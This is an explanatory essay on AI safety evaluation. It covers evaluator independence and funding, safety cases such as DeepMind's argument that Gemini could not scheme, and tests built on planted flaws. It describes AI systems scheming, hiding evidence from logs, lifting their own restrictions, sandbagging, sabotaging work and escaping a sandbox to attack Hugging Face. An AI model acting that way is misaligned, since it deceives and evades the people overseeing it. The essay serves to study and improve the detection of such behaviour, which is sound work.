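Funding could have a similar effect. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluation organisations grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of its donors are especially concerned that AI could cause a catastrophe. An organisation that relies on them might find it harder to raise money after reporting that the danger was small. But donors who want to reduce a danger need to know how large it is, so they have reason to value accuracy.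 Bak-Coleman is more worried about the evaluators' ties to the AI industry, which could make them more lenient.

Warnings are hard to judge once somebody has acted on them. Suppose an evaluator warns that a model could help someone start an epidemic, and the developer withholds the model. If no epidemic follows, the warning may have prevented one, or there may never have been any danger, and neither the evaluator nor a critic can prove which.

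An evaluator can exaggerate more safely when predicting harm from what users will do than when reporting what the model did. If the evaluator reports a prompt that gets past the model's safeguards, anyone with the old version can check it, even after the developer has fixed the flaw.

### Which errors drug regulators get blamed for

Occasionally, events elsewhere show that a warning was needed. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence that it was safe. In countries that had allowed its sale, thousands of children were born with malformed limbs. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal in 1962. If every country had waited, she might have been remembered, if at all, for delaying a useful sedative. A similar comparison may sometimes be possible in AI, when one developer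 withholds a model and a rival releases one with similar capabilities.

Drug regulators have often had more to fear from approving a bad drug than from delaying a good one. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said in 1974 that he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating the agency for failing to approve a new drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals were too frequent to count. Patients harmed by an approved drug may learn the cause, but those who die while a better drug is under review seldom know it could have saved them.

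This can change when the people waiting know what they are waiting for. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters over the slow approval of treatments. In 1992, Congress let the agency collect fees from drug companies, and the FDA agreed to targets for faster drug reviews. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, although FDA staff disputed their analysis.

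Unlike the FDA, which can keep a new drug off the market and can't be swapped for another regulator, most AI evaluators can't stop a release, and developers can choose which evaluators to work with. Developers are also quick to contest an alarm, while few people can challenge a false clearance. Blame could therefore make a government body that can block models more likely to raise an alarm, and a private evaluator that depends on developers for access more likely to clear a model.

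### Who pays AI evaluators and gives them access

Evaluators differ in how much they depend on developers for money. METR says it takes no funding from the leading AI companies (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*), though it acknowledged in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that companies had given it free computing credits and non-public access. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Such funding would resemble the central fund in Gujarat, but on its own it would leave Anthropic free to choose its evaluator. Duflo and colleagues thought that central payment would do little good without random assignment.

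Developers also control access. SE Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (*Very Sane AI Newsletter*, 2026) argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a *Washington Examiner* opinion article, makes a similar point about METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which it says survive "on whatever access they can negotiate".

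Developers can offer less access than they promised. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that CEO Sam Altman had promised in September. There is no sign that OpenAI was punishing an evaluator for a bad report, but an evaluator who wants more access next time has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

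Companies' control over what evaluators publish also varies. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and the companies had a say in which non-public evidence it used. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR will publish the results of its new risk assessments of the company. Anthropic reserves the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but says it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, a law professor quoted by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, expects redactions to become "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Aswad (2026) also asks, in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight.

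Evaluators and developers also know each other socially. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, though a board can approach a future member before announcing the appointment.

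Job prospects could matter too. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from a company while evaluating it, and who also worries that a harsh report would mean no further invitations. Bak-Coleman argues that the AI Evaluator Forum's standards don't adequately address either pressure.

Companies and safety officials told Curi that the field has always been small and close-knit, and people from leading AI companies are well qualified to test models. A former employee may know which logs to ask for and which explanations to doubt. Ties to a developer can therefore make a careful search easier or more effective, but they can also make the findings more uncomfortable to report.

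Sharing an office with a company's employees could help auditors investigate but also make them less critical. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need access to people more than to documents. But he also warned that auditors who work alongside employees and join them for drinks come to see them almost as friends, which makes criticism harder.

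### The dismissals at OpenAI

When outside evaluators need to talk to a developer's employees, they also depend on those employees being willing. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain further what the researchers had done.

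The researchers disputed this account. Korbak said he was told he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes all three lost their jobs because they put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests.

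Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against people who cause it trouble. Outsiders would need to see the messages and the policies to judge what happened.

The dismissals could make evaluation harder even if OpenAI was justified. The researchers feared that the way OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. If employees now think that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will probably say less. Suppose this lowers the detection rate of a careful search in the earlier example from 80% to 50%. Careful work would then find an extra flaw in 6% of jobs instead of 12%, and the bonus needed to make it worthwhile would double to 1,500. Nobody has published evidence of whether OpenAI's employees became less willing to talk.

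### What happens after evaluators report a danger

Evaluators also have less reason to search carefully if developers ignore what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined how companies and policymakers had responded to outside evaluations. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a safety hazard under developers' own policies.

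Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case led to binding action.

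A company that fixed a flaw without announcing the fix, or announced it without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the share of significant findings that companies ignored could be much lower than 86%. But an unannounced fix gives the evaluator little incentive, because the evaluator can't use it to show donors that the work made a difference.

The study also can't show whether evaluators softened their conclusions. It started from published findings, so it would have missed any that an evaluator left out or a developer blocked. Nor does it show how often careful searches found nothing, because the findings it classified as adverse were part of a much larger collection.

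### Whether AI evaluators are actually biased

There is good evidence that AI evaluators depend on developers, but little evidence that this has changed their conclusions. No published study appears to have checked evaluators' reports against independent measurements, as Duflo and colleagues did in Gujarat. Critics mostly describe funding, friendships and access, which give evaluators reasons to be lenient but don't show that they were.

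Some evaluators have plainly reported bad news. In 2025, Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally. Anthropic published that advice, and Apollo later tested early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, so the harsh report did not end the relationship. But one case can't show how often developers react that way or what other evaluators decided not to say.

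A record of alarming findings is some evidence of careful work. In the earlier example, a careful search is four times as likely as a cursory one to find a flaw, so each flaw found multiplies the odds that the evaluator is careful by four. But if evaluators can gain from trivial or exaggerated findings, someone has to verify the findings before counting them.

Research on credit ratings suggests one way to look for bias. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake. Researchers could ask two AI evaluators with different funding to test the same version of a model, and see whether their conclusions diverged more when one stood to lose a contract or access.

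Differences in evaluators' skill would complicate the comparison. METR once measured a score more than twice as high as Anthropic's for the same model on an AI research test, and better elicitation could explain the gap without any bias. Randomly assigning evaluators to models would help separate the effects of a contract from those of skill, but with so few qualified evaluators and major releases, collecting enough comparisons could take years.

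## Safety cases and who has to prove what

If a regulator can stop a model only after someone proves it dangerous, whether a dangerous model is stopped depends heavily on how hard evaluators search and what access they get. A safety case instead requires the developer to show that the system is safe, and the system stays out of use if the argument fails. Britain requires safety cases for offshore oil platforms and nuclear plants, and several AI developers now write something similar for their strongest models.

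### Claims, arguments and evidence

Whoever writes a safety case starts with a top claim, such as "this coding assistant will not leak customer data from our office", and divides it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. The writer also has to argue that the evidence supports the claim. If the assistant leaked nothing in 200 tests, the writer still has to explain why those tests resemble work in the office.

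Modest doubts add up when the top claim needs every smaller claim to be true, as they did for the four premises of an inability claim. When any one of several arguments would be enough to support the top claim, having more of them can reduce the doubt. Two arguments that each have a 20% chance of being wrong will both be wrong only 4% of the time if their errors are independent, but that could rise to 20% if the same hidden fault would invalidate both.

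Critics attack a safety case by stating defeaters, which are reasons why a step in its argument might fail. Some defeaters rebut a claim by giving evidence that it is false. Others undercut a claim by showing that the evidence cited for it doesn't support it, even if the claim is true.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod crash

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Someone told to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to read unclear evidence as a sign of safety. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

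The usual example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had drawn up a safety case for the fleet between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash. The main contractor, BAE Systems, had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified". Many of those involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases".

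One crash can't show how often safety cases go wrong. Haddon-Cave also found incompetence and complacency, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure came from the form of the document and how much from careless work. But people already assumed the aircraft was safe, as Leveson would have predicted, and the safety case became paperwork to support that assumption.

Defenders of safety cases reply that authors can build the search for faults into the method. Assurance 2.0, developed by the safety engineers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, requires authors to look for defeaters (reasons to doubt the argument) and deal with each one until no credible doubt could change the conclusion. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the safety case has failed to establish its conclusion. Both methods help only if somebody will accept that a defeater has succeeded. An author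 who wants to finish can list a serious doubt and then dismiss it as too minor to matter.

### DeepMind's argument that Gemini could not scheme

In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming. It concerned the use of models inside the company, where a model might sabotage code, sabotage research or push people into bad decisions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the argument runs:

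1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness, meaning that it understands its own circumstances well enough to exploit them.
2. A model with these abilities would do well on DeepMind's tests of them.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than people on the stealth tests and failed the awareness tests.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore lacks at least one of the two abilities.
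5. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The first premise depends on a comparison with employees. DeepMind argued that ordinary checks, such as code review and security monitoring, stop all but the most skilled people from doing severe damage. If models face equally effective checks, they would need the same skill to do such damage. The argument is attractive because it doesn't require DeepMind to prove that the model has good goals, which nobody knows how to do.

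Each stealth test gave the model something harmful to do without getting caught. In "Cover your tracks", the model worked as a personal assistant and had to make its user miss an important meeting. It needed to read an email about the meeting, reply to it, delete it and then remove the evidence from a log. Models read the email and sometimes deleted it, but almost never replied to it or removed the evidence from the log. The people who took the test always completed the first three steps and often remembered to clean up the log.

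In most of the awareness tests, the model couldn't finish its task until it noticed and lifted a restriction on itself. For example, it might have to write a long answer when a configuration file allowed only short ones.

DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives results from 50 attempts at each test. Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests, and its best score was 42%, on a test where it had to give itself access to more tools. It did badly on three of the five stealth tests. It succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on the other two, and DeepMind described the 35% result as similar to human performance. By the rule of three, 50 straight failures on a test are compatible with a success rate of nearly 6%.

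DeepMind concluded that the model was below its threshold for this kind of risk. A model reaches that threshold if its stealth and awareness mean that DeepMind "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". To place a model below the threshold, DeepMind therefore has to claim that it can rule this out, which is much stronger than saying that its tests found nothing. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the threshold's wording vague and says it is unclear which tests would show whether a model has reached it.

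### What the outside reviewers found

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) reports a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on the safety case for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. DeepMind explained what it had meant by the top claim before the reviewers started, and they invited DeepMind to comment on a draft near the end.

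DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case, and in other work it had left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own definition before they could continue. They chose more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Top human-level stealth" and "basic situational awareness" had no precise definitions either. Vague terms protect a claim from refutation, because its author can reply that a counterexample wasn't severe enough or that the stealth involved wasn't top-level.

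The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or the model with tools, a memory and people checking its work. "Internal deployment" might have meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs products used by billions of people. The reviewers drew up their own description of the system, with eleven components, and DeepMind's tests covered only one of them, the language model.

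The missing components could change the answer. A model that is bad at working out its situation may not need that ability if its instructions describe the network it is running on. A model that is bad at hiding may still avoid detection if it can spread a harmful action over many steps that each look harmless. The lack of either ability alone may therefore not be sufficient for safety, as the argument assumes, so the reviewers recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

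They argued against the first premise mainly with cases in which people did great damage without much stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

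The Knight Capital loss was below the reviewers' billion-dollar threshold for severe harm. Both events were also accidents, whereas DeepMind was writing about deliberate sabotage. The accidents show that ordinary checks can let a disastrous change through, and a saboteur who submitted such a change would look like someone who had made a mistake. But a company may release thousands of harmless updates for every disastrous one, so a saboteur might not find it easy to cause a disaster. The reviewers mention a third case that fits better. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, deliberately hid huge bets that cost the bank about €4.9 billion in 2008.

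Severe harm might not require scheming. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a researcher tests an AI agent in a badly configured sandbox with powerful credentials and open internet access, and the agent escapes. Three months after the review, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a hacking test that was supposed to contain them. That attack did not cause severe harm by the reviewers' definition, but it makes this route to severe harm more plausible. DeepMind's written argument was about scheming, but its top claim covered any severe harm from a misaligned model, so even a perfect set of scheming tests could not have supported it.

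### How strongly the tests supported the claim

The reviewers graded how strongly the evidence supported each claim. They did not give likelihood ratios, because they thought any numbers would be too subjective.

| Claim | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming needs | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on them | Moderate |
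| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks enough awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The broad claims had weaker support because the tests were narrow. Nine of the eleven awareness tests checked whether the model noticed that a configuration file needed changing, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. A model might also fail them because it gave up early or used its tools badly. Of the five stealth tests, only "Cover your tracks" and one about getting forbidden content past a monitor gave the stealth claim much support. Two others, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro did well, counted slightly against that claim.

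Sandbagging could undermine the stealth and awareness results together. A model that understood its situation might recognise both sets of tests and fail them on purpose. The two halves of the argument would then offer much less protection than two independent ones. DeepMind had named sandbagging as a possibility, but the reviewers found no argument in the safety case for ruling it out.

DeepMind had been unusually open about such doubts. It had already identified ten of the 20 defeaters listed in the reviewers' appendix, including the small size of the human comparison groups, the possibility that AI-written code would get weaker checks than human work, and the fact that AI agents can act faster than anyone can review. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the confirmation bias charge, since DeepMind had clearly looked for problems. But it still expected the case to hold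 in the near future without estimating how much risk the unresolved defeaters left, so it may have given them too little weight.

The review also produced three counter-cases. One was a collection of the objections to the tests. Another was that the comparison with employees fails because AI systems work faster, produce more than people can read, and many copies may make the same mistake at once. The third was that tests of a model can't justify a high-stakes deployment by themselves, and that a company also needs controls on later updates, protection for the software that runs the tests, and managers with the authority to stop a release. All three were meant to show only that DeepMind had not established that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm, not that it would.

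### The reviewers' limits and DeepMind's next steps

The review includes no reply from DeepMind, although the reviewers thank Phuong for the early explanation. They had no access to DeepMind's internal risk analysis, so when they call something missing, they mean DeepMind hadn't published it. They also judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. If it was research, some of their criticisms are unfair. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, which suggests that DeepMind at least meant it to reassure people about the product.

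The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, as Leveson recommends, which may have biased them toward that conclusion. Some had never worked on a safety case before. Bloomfield, who helped create Assurance 2.0, also helped plan and write the review, so it isn't an independent test of that method. The reviewers credit the method with bringing out important concerns, but they also report that many of these were evident on a first, unstructured reading, so a review that took less work might have found much of the same.

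DeepMind used the argument again in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025). The company ran the tests on an early version of Gemini 3 Pro, which solved three of the eleven awareness challenges and one of the four stealth challenges. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind's experts accepted that this could affect users, but thought it very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model wasn't good enough at stealth and awareness.

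DeepMind therefore now gave an absence claim as its reason for not worrying more about bad behaviour that testers had seen. The reasoning is sound if the model lacks those abilities. But if the support for that claim is as weak as the reviewers found it to be for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the evidence of deception deserves more weight.

The reviewers also noticed that the case dealt only with whether a model could scheme, not whether it would. A month after the review, *Realistic honeypot evaluations for scheming propensity* (Krakovna, Lindner and Ho, 2026) described coding tasks in which Gemini models had an opportunity to misbehave. In a realistic internal setting, the models did not scheme unprompted. They sometimes schemed when prompts encouraged them to act more independently or gave them a hidden goal. This work was probably under way before the review appeared. It gives DeepMind a second argument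 for safety, but "the model will not scheme" is also an absence claim, and a model's behaviour may change with its instructions more easily than its abilities do.

### Declared assumptions

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. Three of these assumptions concern the current model. Two are the familiar premises about tasks and elicitation, and the third is that the developer has considered every relevant route to harm.

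Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these for misuse by people, because testers can study what criminals are likely to try and can use helpful-only versions of the model. They don't see how anyone could currently justify them for a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human has thought of, or fail a test deliberately.

They list seven more assumptions for claims about future models. For example, a developer that watches for early warning signs assumes those signs always appear before the dangerous ability, and early enough for the next round of testing to catch them. DeepMind made this kind of assumption when it said its case would also cover Gemini 2.5 Pro's immediate successors for about four months.

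Publishing assumptions gives critics something definite to challenge. DeepMind, for example, could have published the assumption that "Google will check code written by Gemini at least as carefully as code written by employees." An outsider could then ask for the figures, and an employee who knew it was false could say so. But some assumptions remain hard to test. "We have considered every relevant route to harm" is itself an absence claim, so publishing it doesn't make it easier to prove.

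Barnett and Thiergart would stop AI development if evaluations reveal an unacceptable danger or if the developer can't justify its assumptions. Since they believe nobody can yet justify the assumptions about autonomous models, their rule would probably halt work on the most advanced systems now. Readers who think those risks are small will see this as a reason to reject the rule, but they could still accept the requirement to publish the assumptions, which doesn't depend on it.

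Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) makes doubts about its claims visible by putting them in headings. Under the claim that Anthropic's models were weak at complex deception, one heading reads, "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." Another raises the question of whether deception could be distorting the picture. Such headings help readers find a document's weak points quickly but don't resolve them.

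### Conditions that void a case, and an expiry date

A safety case can also include the conditions that would make it invalid. The reviewers recommended measurable limits tied to the model's version, abilities and use, and a new assessment after updates, jumps in ability or new kinds of deployment. They worried that ordinary product work could make DeepMind's case out of date. Customers want agents that understand their surroundings and can plan, so the company was trying to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe.

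With invented thresholds, a clause for DeepMind's case might read:

> This case covers the March 2025 version of the model, used by DeepMind staff with the tools listed in the appendix. It lapses on 1 August 2025, or earlier if any version passes four of the eleven awareness tests or three of the five stealth tests, or if the model gains permission to change monitoring software.

Anyone with the test results or the list of permissions could then show that the case had lapsed, without having to prove that the model was dangerous. The clause has to fix the list of tests as well as the pass marks, because dropping a test could keep a model below a limit it would otherwise have crossed. DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives the number of stealth tests as five in one place and four in another.

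The expiry date deals with changes that nobody notices. If there is a 3% chance each month that an unnoticed change makes a case false, the chance that it has become false is about 11% after four months and 31% after a year. An expiry date requires the developer to check the case again or stop relying on it, rather than letting it stand until a critic finds the change. A short period can be wasteful for a system that hardly changes, and people may start to approve renewals without much thought if they come too often.

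A safety case may be well written even if no one understands it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that companies can now generate convincing safety documents with AI. They propose that the person who approves a deployment should have to explain the argument, predict what would follow from a change, and say what they don't understand. They designed questions to assess this but haven't yet tried them on anyone.

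They also adapted DeepMind's case for an imaginary robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. They dropped its premise about oversight, because a customer can't assume that its own code reviewers are as good as Google's. A case that holds for the developer may therefore fail for the people who buy the model.

### Whether a new burden of proof removes the asymmetry

The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous. Evaluators can prove the danger in 10 of those 20, and can convince everyone that 20 of the 80 safe models are safe. The evidence on the other 70 is inconclusive, and 10 of them are dangerous.

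| Rule | Models released | Dangerous models released | Safe models held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critics have to prove danger | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Developers have to prove safety | 20 | 0 | 60 |
| Developers have to prove safety, and their extra work settles half of the inconclusive cases | 50 | 0 | 30 |

Moving the burden to developers prevents 10 false clearances but causes 60 false alarms, so the asymmetry remains, in the opposite direction. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the 10 dangerous models would do and on what people lose by going without the 60 safe ones.

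The last row gives a better argument for safety cases. Developers have the model, the records and the money, and they have a reason to produce good evidence if they can't release a model without it. Putting the burden of proof on them therefore reduces the asymmetry in cost and access, but not the logical asymmetry. This works only if developers can settle inconclusive cases by doing more work. If no amount of work would satisfy the reviewers, a developer gains nothing by trying and will put its effort into getting the rule changed.

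The reviewers came close to setting an impossible standard. They criticised DeepMind for not proving that the model wasn't sandbagging, which would mean proving an absence. They also noted that testing from the outside can't demonstrate the one-in-a-billion failure probability typically expected of systems that could cause severe harm. Even a developer with a perfectly safe model couldn't meet that standard with tests.

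Many of their other objections came with a remedy, such as narrowing the top claim or testing the model together with its tools and monitors. A developer can act on such an objection, and a third party can check whether it has done so. Balanced resolution therefore gives critics a duty too, which is to say what evidence would rescue a case they think fails, or admit that none would.

In practice, developers have taken on little of this burden. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches none of the company's thresholds "will be deemed to pose an acceptable level of risk". DeepMind requires a safety case only when a model reaches one of its critical levels. Stealth and awareness now belong to a lower category, for which the company promises regular risk assessments but not a full safety case. Its own governance staff decide whether the remaining risk is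 acceptable. A developer in this position has to prove that a model is safe only after its own tests suggest that it might not be.

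## Testing the test: planted flaws and known positives

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case graded its evidence in words rather than numbers. Evaluators can measure a test's strength by running it on known positives, which are models that certainly have the flaw in question, and counting how many it detects. Medical laboratories routinely run a sample that contains a virus alongside their patients' samples, and they discard the whole batch of results if the test doesn't detect the virus in that sample.

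### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo gives the general principle in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018). A claim has passed a severe test if the test would probably have found flaws, had there been any. If a method was almost certain to support the claim whether or not it was true, the result is "bad evidence, no test". Mayo (2004) applies this principle to the absence of errors. If a search would very probably have detected an error and did not, that is a good indication that the error is absent.

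Mayo's book gives the example of cancer trials at Duke University between 2007 and 2010, which enrolled more than 100 patients. The researchers used a model meant to predict which chemotherapy would suit each patient. They should have tested it on data they had not used to build it. According to a student who raised concerns, they removed more than half of the original samples and kept only those that fitted the model best. The model could hardly have failed a test on the remaining samples. When researchers elsewhere kept the data for building the model separate from the data for testing it, its predictions were no better than chance.

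A claim can be probable without being well tested. Physicists thought the Higgs particle probably existed long before experiments demonstrated it around 2012.

### Planting bugs in software

Software engineers have used known positives since the 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed a method now called fault seeding. Somebody adds bugs to a program and keeps a list. Testers who haven't seen the list then look for bugs of any kind. If they find 16 of 20 planted bugs and 8 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real bugs too, so the program had about 10 real bugs and about 2 remain. This estimate uses the same arithmetic as capture-recapture.

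This formula is no help when the testers find no real bugs, because it estimates that there are none even if they missed most of the planted ones. The evaluator then needs an estimate of how likely a flaw was before the search. Suppose, as in the example of careful and cursory evaluators, there was a 20% chance that a model had one real flaw. Testers who find 16 of 20 planted flaws have the careful evaluator's detection rate of about 80%. If they find nothing else, the probability of a real flaw falls to

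(0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 4.8%.

Testers who find only 4 of the 20 planted flaws are no better than the cursory evaluator, and their clean result lowers the probability of a flaw only to 16.7%. The client can now tell whether it paid for a thorough search or a cursory one.

Twenty planted flaws give only a rough estimate of the detection rate. Finding 16 of them gives a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 94% for the true rate. The probability of a real flaw after a clean result could therefore be anywhere from 1.4% to 9.8%.

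The calculation also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose the 20% combines a 10% chance of a flaw like the planted ones and a 10% chance of an unfamiliar flaw that this search cannot find. A clean result then lowers the total only to 13%, most of which is the chance of an unfamiliar flaw.

Mayo (2025) raises a similar objection to Bayes factors, which measure evidence by comparing how well two hypotheses predict a result. A Bayes factor can strongly favour a claim that nobody has properly checked for flaws, partly because the two hypotheses may not cover every possibility. Comparing "no flaw" with "a flaw like the planted ones" leaves out flaws that nobody thought to plant.

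In 2014, René Just and colleagues tested how well artificial bugs stand in for real ones, using 357 real bugs from five open-source programs. For 73% of the real bugs, adding a test that exposed the bug also exposed artificial bugs that the earlier tests had missed. Artificial bugs were therefore a useful guide to test quality, but more than a quarter of the real bugs had no good artificial stand-in.

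### Paying evaluators to find planted flaws

Planted flaws also make careful work easier to reward. In the earlier example, a careful search cost 90 more than a cursory one, and the evaluator needed a bonus of more than 750 per flaw found because only one model in five had a flaw. If the client plants a flaw, there is always one to find, and a careful search is 60 percentage points more likely to find it. Any bonus above 150 then makes careful work the better choice, because the expected gain exceeds the extra cost (0.6 × 150 = 90).

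At these break-even levels, the client pays a careful evaluator the same average bonus in both cases, 120 per job. But the evaluator receives a bonus in four jobs out of five instead of about one in six, which makes the income much easier for a small organisation to depend on. The client also knows what it planted, so it needn't pay for a harmless quirk that an evaluator reports as a flaw.

An evaluator who expects exactly one planted flaw may stop after finding it. The client can prevent this by varying the number, sometimes planting none, and revealing the list only after receiving the report. If only one model in four contained a planted flaw, the break-even bonus would rise to 600. Someone other than the developer should choose the flaws, because a developer that wants an impressive clean report could plant obvious ones and advertise the high detection rate.

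### Models with something to hide

AI researchers plant flaws by training a model to have them. They call the result a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) trained models to answer like a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Most of the other training prompts contained a wrong password, so the models would learn to respond only to the right one. Researchers could use the password to confirm that the ability was still there, then test whether someone without the password could draw it out. A few good demonstrations were often enough to do this.

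In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim of pleasing the systems that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which failed, could only chat with the model, while the others could also study its internals and training data. Because all four teams investigated the same flawed model, the exercise couldn't show how often such teams would report a hidden aim in a model that had none.

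In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK's AI Security Institute tested auditors on benign models as well as sandbagging ones. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a password. The other three were benign, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbaggers. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagger and no more than 50% to each benign model, and support its accusations with understandable evidence.

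In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity, but could not train them. It accused all three benign models of sandbagging and missed one of the two sandbaggers, so it classified only one of the five correctly. In the second phase it had another 80 hours and could train the models, and it got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

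Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the benign models as well. It was therefore better at removing sandbagging than at identifying which models were sandbagging. That may be enough for a developer that only wants to know how capable its model is. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that underperforms for its own reasons, and that ten models, including five from a practice game, and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

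Anthropic then tested a lighter version of the audit it uses before releasing models. Researchers trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and prepared two benign ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*). An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts for each model. A researcher who plays a similar role in real audits had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly.

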